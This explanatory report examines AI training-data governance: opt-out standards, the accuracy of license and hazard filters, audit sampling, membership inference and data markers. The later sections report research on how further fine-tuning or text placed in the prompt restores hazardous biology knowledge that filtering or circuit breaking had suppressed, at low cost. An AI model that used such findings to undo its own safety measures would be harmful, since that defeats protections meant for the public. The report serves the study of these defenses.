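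The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has worked for nearly two years on a common way to express such preferences. An August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), lets people allow or disallow two uses of a file, AI training and search. If two statements about the same file conflict, the stricter one applies. Without a statement, the preference is "unknown", and the draft does not specify what a developer should then do. It also does not require anyone to follow a preference.

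The standard is behind schedule. IETF meeting notes describe a failed attempt to reach consensus, after which the chairs cut back the most contentious terms. The status page for Keller and Thomson's 2025 version listed August 2026 as the target for submitting the vocabulary for publication, but that month's draft carried a warning that it did not reflect consensus. According to Cooper, by early November the group had mostly agreed on what counts as training and as search, but was still arguing about other uses, such as looking up pages to answer a user's question.

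Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI plan to support a simpler signal by 2027. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted on October 30, 2026, proposes a single name that stands for all AI training in a robots.txt file. A site could use it to refuse training on everything except, say, its press kit. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but it would solve the problem of overlooked crawlers, at least for these four companies.

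Some sites will have to refuse again. Sasson (2026) writes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that an existing asterisk rule does not count as a refusal under the new signal. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that rules for its own crawlers will continue to apply. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out on March 1, 2027. Sites that rely on those tags will lose their protection unless they opt out another way.

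The new signal still applies to paths on one site, so it would not help the writer with the reposts of her essay.

### Removal on request or permission first

Developers who favor opt-outs argue mainly from scale. Nobody could contact the owners of billions of pages, and many pages have no identifiable owner. Perfect removal is also impossible, because copies spread and change. A developer of CommonPool's download program cited practicality as the reason it did not check robots.txt. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of image links, one of its creators replied that the hosting site was responsible because the dataset contained only links.

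A strict permission rule would affect more than AI companies. Longpre and colleagues warn that broad refusals already shut out archives and academic researchers. Common Crawl, a web archive, reports that more than 10,000 research articles cite it.

Creators reply that an opt-out gives them work they never agreed to do. They have to discover each dataset, find their material in it and file a request. Hong and colleagues cite legal scholars who doubt that such a process amounts to meaningful consent. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system" and proposes a system for consent and payment.

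The difficulty of removal supports the creators' case at least as much as the developers'. If nobody can fully withdraw a work after a crawl, developers can only reliably ask permission before it. Developers can answer that they never needed permission, because fair use or the EU's exception covers training, but that legal argument does not depend on how hard removal is. Openly licensed corpora avoid the dispute because the owners of the material have already given permission, but these corpora contain much less text.

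Developers could honor many more refusals without contacting every owner. A search for near-copies, like the one Popescu ran on Java files, could extend a refusal from one address to most other copies of the same work. Someone would have to check that the person refusing owns the work, since otherwise anyone could have another person's writing removed. The search would still miss short excerpts and heavily edited copies. A developer with such a system could promise to search for every work registered before a certain date and remove the matches before training the next model, but could not realistically promise that no copy remains.

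## How much gets through at pretraining scale, and can an audit detect it?

If one file in 20 is restricted, a scanner as accurate as ScanCode would leave about five million restricted files in a corpus of 500 million. Anyone with access to the corpus could detect that many by reading a few hundred random files. To show that fewer than 1,000 remain, they would have to read more than a million. Outsiders can usually test only the finished model, and such tests are too unreliable to settle whether a particular file was in the training data.

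### A worked example

As before, the number of restricted files left after filtering is the number of files × prevalence × (1 − recall). The number of unrestricted files lost depends on precision as well:

unrestricted files lost = restricted files found × (1 − precision) / precision

At a precision of 75 percent, for example, a filter loses one unrestricted file for every three restricted files it finds.

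This example uses a hypothetical corpus of 500 million source files, close to the 528 million that BigCode used for its largest StarCoder 2 model. The share of restricted files is set at 5 percent purely for illustration. The filter is assumed to have the same recall (0.7875) and precision (0.7456) as ScanCode had on source files in the test by Wolter and colleagues.

| Quantity | Calculation | Files |
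|---|---|---:|
| Restricted before filtering | 500,000,000 × 0.05 | 25,000,000 |
| Restricted and removed | 25,000,000 × 0.7875 | 19,687,500 |
| Restricted and left in | 25,000,000 × 0.2125 | 5,312,500 |
| Unrestricted and lost | 19,687,500 × 0.2544 / 0.7456 | about 6,717,000 |
| All files left | 500,000,000 − 19,687,500 − 6,717,000 | about 473,600,000 |

The filter reduces the restricted share from 5 percent to 1.1 percent. But a developer who promised to exclude these files would still have included about 5.3 million of them, and would have lost 6.7 million usable files. To leave fewer than 1,000 restricted files, the scanner would need a recall above 99.996 percent, or less than one miss per 25,000 restricted files.

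These results are approximate. The recall figure comes from about 160 licenses, and an error of six percentage points would change the number of restricted files left to 3.8 million or 6.8 million. Wolter and colleagues also scored each license separately, while a corpus builder makes one decision per file. If a file contains both a GPL and an MIT notice and the scanner finds only the GPL, the test records a miss, although the builder would correctly exclude the file. If the scanner mistakes MIT for BSD, the test records an error that doesn't change the builder's decision. The estimate of lost files is less certain than the estimate of restricted files left, because precision changes with prevalence and the test measured it for all licenses together.

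More seriously, the estimate of restricted files is too low, because the test did not count GPL files without a notice as misses.

### Adding a second scanner

Suppose a builder also runs Nomos, which missed 23.1 percent of licenses in the same test, and removes every file that either scanner flags. A restricted file then stays only if both scanners miss it. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2125 × 0.2312, or 4.9 percent, of restricted files, which would leave 1.2 million instead of 5.3 million. Seven independent scanners with similar miss rates would bring the number below 1,000.

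The test results suggest that the misses are far from independent. If they were, both scanners would have found the same license about 61 percent of the time. The hybrid method, which relied mainly on licenses that both scanners reported, had a recall of 75 percent. Treating the hybrid as the overlap between the scanners gives a rough estimate for each removal rule in the 500-million-file example:

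| Files the builder removes | Restricted files left | Unrestricted files lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged by ScanCode | 5.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Flagged by Nomos | 5.8 million | 4.1 million |
| Flagged by both | 6.3 million | 3.0 million |
| Flagged by either | 4.8 million | 7.8 million |

On this estimate, adding Nomos catches about 550,000 more restricted files, rather than the four million expected under independence. The real gain may be somewhat larger, because the hybrid took a version number from ScanCode when Nomos gave none, and so found more than a strict overlap would have.

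Removing a file only when both scanners flag it is reasonable for someone who wants to keep as much code as possible, but it leaves a million more restricted files in the corpus than using ScanCode alone. A developer who has promised to exclude copyleft code should remove any file that either scanner flags.

Two scanners tend to miss the same files because both depend on the text of a notice. If 10 percent of restricted files have no notice, 2.5 million of them will stay in the corpus however many scanners the builder runs. A detector that uses different evidence should help more. The builder could compare every file with code from copyleft projects, or trace it to its first known project, as the audits of The Stack did. This can catch copied files that never had a notice, but like the audits, it would miss edited copies. It would also flag permissive libraries that copyleft projects had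 borrowed, so the builder would lose many more usable files.

### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose a reviewer reads *n* random files from the filtered corpus and finds no violation. If a share *p* of the corpus is restricted, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen files and finds no violation, the 95 percent upper bound on *p*, the restricted share of the corpus, is about 3/*n*. At that value of *p*, the chance of finding no violation is 5 percent. After 10,000 clean files, up to 0.03 percent of the corpus could still be restricted, or 150,000 files in 500 million. To lower the bound to 1,000 files, the reviewer would have to read 1.5 million files without finding a violation. At one minute per file, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

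Large failures can be found with a much smaller sample. In the worked example, where 1.1 percent of the remaining files are restricted, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one restricted file about 97 percent of the time. A developer has little excuse for not running a check of this size, but passing it would show only that less than about 1 percent of the corpus is restricted.

The same arithmetic applies to testing a scanner. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one restricted file in 25,000, a tester would need about 75,000 files known to be restricted, and the scanner would have to find every one.

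The reviewer makes mistakes too. If she recognizes only a share *s* of the restricted files she reads, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *s*). A reviewer who recognizes half of them and finds none in 10,000 files can rule out only totals above 300,000 violations, whereas one who misses nothing could rule out totals above 150,000. Wolter and colleagues thought a second reviewer unnecessary because a license is either present in a file or not. That is reasonable for explicit notices, but a reviewer who reads only the file can't recognize a GPL file whose notice is missing. Her *s* for such files is close to zero, so a clean sample is almost no evidence that they are absent unless she also looks up each file's history.

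The reviewer's false alarms also matter. If she wrongly flags one clean file in 1,000, she will report about ten violations in a clean sample of 10,000. Someone then has to check each one before the developer concludes that the filter failed.

### Searching an open corpus

A creator can search a public corpus for a particular file. Infini-gram, a search system for very large text collections, uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. Passages that begin with the same words are next to each other in the list, so a program can look up a phrase of any length without reading the whole corpus.

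In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used infini-gram to find texts that were absent from the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They checked every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each candidate text against the corpus, and accepted the text as absent if fewer than 20 percent of its runs appeared there. The accepted texts still shared 5.3 percent of their runs with the corpus on average. No candidate passed among arXiv papers or in a collection of mathematical proofs and code, so the team had to leave both out.

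This overlap makes it hard to define when a text counts as being in the corpus. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text absent from the corpus may share long passages with it, and that a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches the original. Renaming the variables in a short function, for example, would break many of its 13-token runs.

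Even so, corpus search is probably the best tool an individual creator has. The programmer who asked BigCode to remove her Python script could search for its text and find copies under other people's accounts, which a search for her username would miss. But corpus search cannot find restricted files that nobody thinks to look for, and the largest commercial developers do not publish their corpora.

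### Testing the model for traces of a file

Without the corpus, an outsider can try membership inference, which uses a model's behavior to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The simplest test measures how predictable the text is to the model:

score = average of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A high score may mean that the model trained on the text or just that the text is ordinary. More elaborate tests try to separate these explanations. One divides the score by the text's compressed size, and another, ReCaLL, measures how the score changes when the text follows an unrelated passage.

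Researchers usually summarize the results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

*Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) introduced TraWiC, an early test that looked promising for detecting whether a code file was in a model's training data. TraWiC hides names, strings and comments in the file and asks the model to fill them in, then a classifier uses the number of matches to decide whether the file was in the training data. According to the abstract, TraWiC detected 83.87 percent of the code used to train a model, but in the detailed results that figure is its overall accuracy on SantaCoder, a small code model. It recognized 89.1 percent of the training files and wrongly flagged 28.4 percent of the others.

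These rates imply that about 70 percent of the test files were training files, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 70 percent. SantaCoder's developers also excluded files with very few or very many comments. Since TraWiC uses comments as evidence, it may have learned partly to recognize the kind of file they excluded.

Later tests on code are less encouraging. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine methods on eight code models, using functions from known training corpora and functions written after the models' release. On Python, eight methods had average AUCs between 0.51 and 0.61, and the ninth, ReCaLL, reached 0.80. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unseen functions, most methods found about 10 percent of the training functions, and ReCaLL found 28 percent.

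Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 copyleft functions, 100 of which were in the training data. At those rates, a typical method would correctly flag 10 and wrongly flag 45. ReCaLL would correctly flag 28, still fewer than its 45 false alarms.

Even these results are probably too favorable, because the unseen functions were newer than the training functions. When the team used unseen code from 2026, the AUC of the simplest method rose from 0.58 to 0.74, although the models and the training functions stayed the same. The score apparently depended in part on the age of the code. ReCaLL had a similar advantage, since the text it placed before each function came from the same recent code as the unseen functions. It also scored about 0.8 on the two CodeLlama models, even though their documentation does not establish that they trained on either corpus.

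Editing the code weakens most of the methods further. On StarCoder2-7B, the simplest method's AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.55 when the team renamed identifiers in the training functions, and to 0.48 when they instead rewrote up to half of the lines. Programmers routinely rename and rearrange code they copy, so this matters even when no one is deliberately disguising it.

Shi and colleagues removed most of the misleading differences between training and unseen texts by matching them on wording, and on date and quality where they had the data. They then checked that a classifier given only the words, without the model, did no better than chance. Of 18 membership tests, the best had an average AUC of 0.68. The more effective tests averaged 0.59 on Python, 0.64 on Java, and up to 0.90 on sets of curated math problems, so membership inference can work on some kinds of data. Without this matching, individual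 AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, some up and some down.

More computation does not solve the problem. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how training on the text changes a model's behavior. Under ordinary training conditions, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It reached 0.74 for one small model that trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it. Their models had at most about a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over exactly to much larger ones. An outsider couldn't afford to use this method on a leading commercial model anyway.

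An owner of thousands of files could try to combine many weak signals into a strong one. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this would still not prove the model was trained on them. To show that a high score is suspicious, the owner needs to know how the same model would have scored the files without training on them, and nobody outside the company can train that model. Comparing the files with newer ones is a poor substitute because the difference in age could also affect the scores. Unpublished drafts are a poor substitute too, because people quote and discuss published work, which may make the published version more predictable to the model even if the developer left out the work itself.

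### Planted markers and verbatim output

Zhang and colleagues describe a way around this problem for creators who plan ahead. A publisher picks a nine-digit number at random and adds it to an article before posting it. Later, the publisher measures how predictable the model finds that number compared with 999 other random numbers. If the model did not train on the marked article, the real number is no more likely than any of the others to come first. The chance that it does so by luck is at most 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the real marker ranks among the top *k* of *M* equally likely alternatives, the false-alarm rate is at most

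k / M

The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data or of how the developer trained the model, but it assumes that the publisher chose the number at random. A skeptical judge would therefore probably want a record of that choice from before publication.

A marker is useful only if the model learns it, which takes a lot of repetition. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.748 for detecting 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times, while repeating short and medium-length sequences 100 times did not help detection. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted texts into training corpora 0 to 256 times and found that membership tests improved with the number of copies. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left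 no memorized trace in the final model. A test that finds no trace of a file therefore doesn't show that the developer excluded it.

Repetition also makes a marker easy to remove. Developers routinely delete passages that recur across documents, and in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), a standard filter for exact matches removed about half of the identical 100-word markers. The paper proposes describing one invented fact in many different ways, and these descriptions escaped a filter for near-copies because no two were similar enough. A large publisher could spread them over many pages, but a programmer with one short script has no room for them. Neither kind of marker helps with works that developers have already collected.

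Long verbatim output is also strong evidence, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a distinctive passage by chance. But such output is rare. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) prompted four open models with the openings of functions known to be in their training data. They compared the outputs with those of earlier versions or closely related models that had not had the same exposure to the data. Only 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the functions came out nearly word for word from the tested model but not from its comparison model.

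The comparison with the earlier model matters because a model can sometimes predict a short function without having trained on it. For one set of Python functions, the later model reproduced 1.6 percent nearly word for word, but the earlier model had already reproduced 1.2 percent. An outsider who saw only the later model's output might have treated all of it as evidence that the functions were in the training data.

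Searching the output for matching text also misses code a model has rewritten. Meeus and colleagues used coding agents to run the original and generated functions on the same inputs. Depending on the dataset, 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the functions behaved like the original on at least 80 percent of the inputs, shared little text with it, and had no equivalent among the functions the earlier model generated. The team chose functions with distinctive logic, so these rates do not apply to code in general. The search for copied text would have missed more than 90 percent of the functions the agents flagged.

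### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, they name large public datasets, describe their crawlers, and list the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content. They also report the amount of text as a broad range. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the highest range, which is more than 10 trillion tokens.

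The freelance writer in the earlier example could learn from such a summary whether the magazine's site was among the larger sources. If the site isn't listed, it could still be among the other 90 percent of domains. Even if it is listed, she can't tell whether the company used her essay or collected a copy from somewhere else.

Named public datasets are more useful. If a company lists The Stack v2, for instance, a programmer can search that corpus for her file. A match would give her a specific question to ask, but it would not prove that the company trained on the file, which the company may have filtered out first. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers to give a high-level description of their datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted material, as almost any corpus of web pages does.

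Neither law requires a company to publish its filters' recall, the number of restricted files it found, or the results of a random sample. Any of these would be better evidence of how much restricted material gets through than a list of domains. A company could also keep a hash and source address for every training file and let creators check their own files against the list, without publishing the corpus. This would identify exact copies with near certainty but miss any reformatted file.

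## How well do filters remove hazardous material from pretraining data?

In the most detailed public experiment, a list of about 6,000 technical terms caught 98 percent of test documents on hazardous biology, but most of the web pages it flagged were harmless. A model trained on the filtered text scored 34 percent on a four-choice test of related knowledge, compared with 43 percent for a model trained on unfiltered text and 25 percent for guessing. Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller drop, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Commercial developers also report filtering their data, but usually in a sentence or two and without error rates.

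### Why hazard is harder to label than a license

Hazardous documents carry no label comparable to a GPL notice, so someone has to judge how much the text would help a person cause mass harm. That depends on what the person already knows and what else they can find. The same laboratory method may be routine in vaccine research and useful for making a weapon, so experts can reasonably disagree about a paper that describes it. Published measurements of how often they disagree are hard to find.

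A filter can't reliably tell hazardous science from harmless science by word choice, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations (*Mark, Don't Erase*, 2026). A filter that scores one document at a time also can't detect hazardous knowledge that a model could piece together from many harmless documents, and removing all of those documents would remove much of biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, but still describes dual-use information (useful for both good and harm) as hard to filter well.

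The lack of labels also makes a hazard filter hard to test. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they asked language models to write some. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used an existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, instead of drawing its own line between acceptable and hazardous text. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers on these topics and 66,360 on general biology. *Deep Ignorance* calls the first group proxy documents because they stand in for text that would be too dangerous to study openly.

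### A word list and a small classifier

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages, which the team prepared and ran as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracts technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then checks whether each term is relevant to biological risk. The team keeps a term only if proxy papers account for at least 40 percent of its occurrences, which leaves 6,178 terms.
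2. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two.
3. ModernBERT-Large, a small language model trained as a classifier, scores the remaining documents in chunks. The filter removes a document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

The second stage can be left out, in which case the filter removes every document with two or more listed terms.

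The team first trained its models on 500 billion tokens of web text from 410 million documents, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific text. The word list alone removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in the second. Adding the classifier in the second phase reduced the share of documents removed to 4.96 percent. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1 percent to training compute.

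The team published error rates only for the word list:

| Test documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same documents plus web pages | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The second recall figure adds little, because the team chose the web pages from those the word list had already flagged, so they can't reveal any misses. The pages do give a rough idea of the word list's precision on ordinary web text. Of the 74,865 pages Llama labeled, it classified 8,538, or 11 percent, as containing proxy knowledge. The true share may be lower, since the team told Llama to count borderline cases.

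If those pages are typical, only about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from the first phase contained proxy knowledge. At a recall of 98 percent, the filter would have left about 80,000 proxy documents in the corpus. The real number is probably higher, because the test documents were papers from the same collection as the word list, or rewrites that kept their technical terms, while a web page can explain the same ideas in plain language.

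The team did not measure either stage's accuracy on the actual training corpus, because labeling enough documents would have been too difficult. It inferred from the models' low test scores that recall was high enough. It also read a small sample of the documents that both stages flagged, including a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. Most of the posts removed from Stack Exchange were probably false alarms.

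These mistakes happened partly because the team deliberately set a low threshold for removing documents, 0.0105 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter would have removed only 0.94 percent of the first-phase documents.

### What the filtered models still knew

*Deep Ignorance* compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, with some of the remaining text repeated to replace what the filters had removed.

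WMDP-Bio is a flawed test, because always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent. Three language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw only the answer choices. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, leaving 868. It also created a version of the test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. For each question, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer and picks the most probable one. Guessing gives 25 percent on both versions.

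| Test | Unfiltered | Word list only | Word list, plus classifier in second phase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proxy biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
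| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the version with separately scored answers, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version. They may have learned to eliminate implausible answers without knowing the right one, or they may have learned some of the biology from text that the filter missed or kept. The team ruled out the possibility that filtering had left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, because extra practice on them raised the scores of filtered and unfiltered models by the same two points.

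General ability hardly changed, although the filter removed about a twelfth of the documents. In a summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the team concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. These results support that view for subjects far from biology, but they are weaker evidence for subjects close to it, since only four of the 57 MMLU subjects are biological or medical topics near the filter's target. Small differences between the models also mean little. For example, the seven-point gain on LAMBADA has no obvious connection to biology.

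The unfiltered model did not have much hazardous knowledge. The team stopped training once the model passed 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 72 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the same filter would work for a model that learns much more from each document.

### When the labels are nearly exact

Protein models show how well filtering can work when developers can tell with little guesswork which items to remove. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and public databases record each protein's source organism. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these records to remove all viral proteins, then trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

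Filtering reduced the models' ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the loss was statistically significant only for the two largest models. For the largest, the average correlation with laboratory measurements fell by 0.124. One family of viruses accounted for most of this loss, and two others showed almost none, even though the team had removed nearly every labeled item, including proteins from those two families. The unfiltered model may have learned little about those two families, or a model may be able to learn enough about them from nonviral proteins. Performance on nonviral proteins was largely unchanged.

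### Further training and text in the prompt

To test tamper resistance, *Deep Ignorance* trained its models further on the 24,453 proxy papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the exam questions came from the same collection of papers.

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal representation of hazardous text while leaving its representation of other text unchanged. One version also trains the model while artificial disturbances to its internal state push it toward the unwanted answers.

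Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice, and filtering slightly better when the answers were scored separately. Further training on the proxy papers quickly brought the circuit-broken models back to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models improved too, but remained noticeably below that level after 10,000 steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

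This is a large improvement over earlier safeguards, which attackers could generally undo within a few hundred steps. But 10,000 steps is still a small obstacle, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs about $50 in computing time. They also say the run is enough to recover the lost performance, a harsher conclusion than the original results support. In their own experiment, they restored the largest protein model's performance on viral proteins for $47 to $79.

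Data may be the greater obstacle for an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous documents would be harder to collect than proxy papers. But an attacker would not need to write exam questions, so a comparable set of papers would probably cost less. The paper does not test how much an attacker could achieve with fewer or worse documents.

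Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The team took 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

A user who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that can read it. The finding matters more for models that can search the web, because they may find and combine papers the user would have missed. A company that keeps its weights private could also use the finding by training a filtered model for everyone and giving only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

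Circuit breaking reduced the models' use of information in the prompt, so it and filtering cover different weaknesses. Models with both resisted the widest range of attacks, but none of them withstood an attack that combined further training on the proxy papers with an abstract in the prompt.

The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping the model would learn wrong facts. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the proxy tests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success by repeatedly adjusting the model, while pretraining it on filtered text, to make it worse at predicting medical text, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. An attacker would then need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model to the unfiltered model's level.

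### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built several kinds of classifier:

- a small language model trained on labeled harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules in its prompt describing what to flag
- a comparison of how predictable a document is to an ordinary model and to one specialized in harmful text
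- a very fast classifier based on single words and pairs of words
- a list of names associated with weapons, which scores a document by how densely they occur

On the test documents written by language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small model came next with 0.94. A classifier with an F1 score of 0.94 can have a recall as low as 89 percent.

The test documents were also unusually easy to tell apart. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Real web pages and papers often mix harmful and harmless material.

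Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model for the main filter. They also tried having Claude check the documents the small model flagged. A model trained on the data filtered with this second check did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data, even though Claude had been the best classifier in the earlier test. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. If so, the F1 scores are a poor guide to how well any of these filters works on a real corpus. The team read samples of the flagged text and found that the filter had classified them correctly, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

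With the small model alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they measure it against the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

In absolute terms, the filtered model got about three more questions wrong in every hundred. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22 to 44 percent. The team also tried several thresholds and reported this result for one that worked well, so a fresh experiment might show a somewhat weaker result.

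The *Deep Ignorance* filter with the added classifier lowered the score on the full WMDP-Bio test from 52.8 to 41.2 percent, a 42 percent reduction on the same measure. The questions and models differed, so this doesn't establish which filter is better. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only about nine points above chance, which limited how far any filter could lower its score.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on how filtering affects neighboring subjects. They tested performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, which an overly aggressive filter would damage most, and found no significant loss at the chosen threshold. They did not report what share of the corpus they removed, and they left the effect of further training on harmful text to future work.

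### Known illegal images in LAION-5B

Outsiders can check a filter more directly when the corpus is public and someone has already identified the prohibited items. The German nonprofit LAION tried to filter illegal material out of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion links to captioned images, before releasing it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the collection still contained links to images of child sexual abuse.

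Thiel used hashes of known illegal images, including some that still match after small changes to an image. He also searched for similar images and used classifiers. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset at once.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. LAION (2024) reports that it checked the collection against 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organizations and a further list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Many of the other links were probably dead.

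That is about one link in 2.6 million. A reviewer looking at random images would have needed to examine nearly eight million to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single one. Matching against lists of known items is far more practical, but it only works if someone has already identified the image. The lists from the two organizations produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list, which came from an audit done after the release.

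LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on links to suspected illegal images known to its partners. The collection could contain more illegal images, because LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized images and images saved in another format, and because no list includes images that nobody has reported.

LAION also removed many images that matched no list. Most of the known illegal images had scored above 0.95 on a classifier for unsafe content. In one version of the new dataset, LAION dropped every image that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in its text, which removed 65 million images, or 1.1 percent. In a second version, it used a threshold of 0.45 and removed 176 million, or 3 percent. The first version lost about 29,000 images for every link on the lists. That loss is reasonable for material this harmful, especially since the dataset remains almost as large as before.

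LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep child abuse images out of a web-scale dataset, and recommended that other dataset builders obtain hash lists too. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the new release but called for withdrawing models trained on the old one that could still produce such images. Runway ML had just taken down an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that Stanford had identified as the most popular model for making explicit images.

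### What developers disclose about their own filters

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. Neither document gives the filters' error rates or the share of text they removed.

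To test what an attacker could achieve, OpenAI trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as it could. The company's safety advisers concluded that the model still fell short of the "High" level for biological and chemical risk. This is useful evidence about the finished model, but it doesn't show whether the filter helped, because OpenAI published no comparison with an unfiltered version, which might also have fallen short.

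Later disclosures are no more detailed:

- For GPT-5, OpenAI describes using safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, and gives sexual content involving minors as an example.
- For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as measures against illegal content.
- For a model called Beam, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to the future.

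Anthropic wrote its sentence in answer to a question in the European Commission's template. The Commission asks only for a general description of how a company removes illegal content. Most hazardous biology is lawful, published science, so a company can fill in the template without mentioning it.

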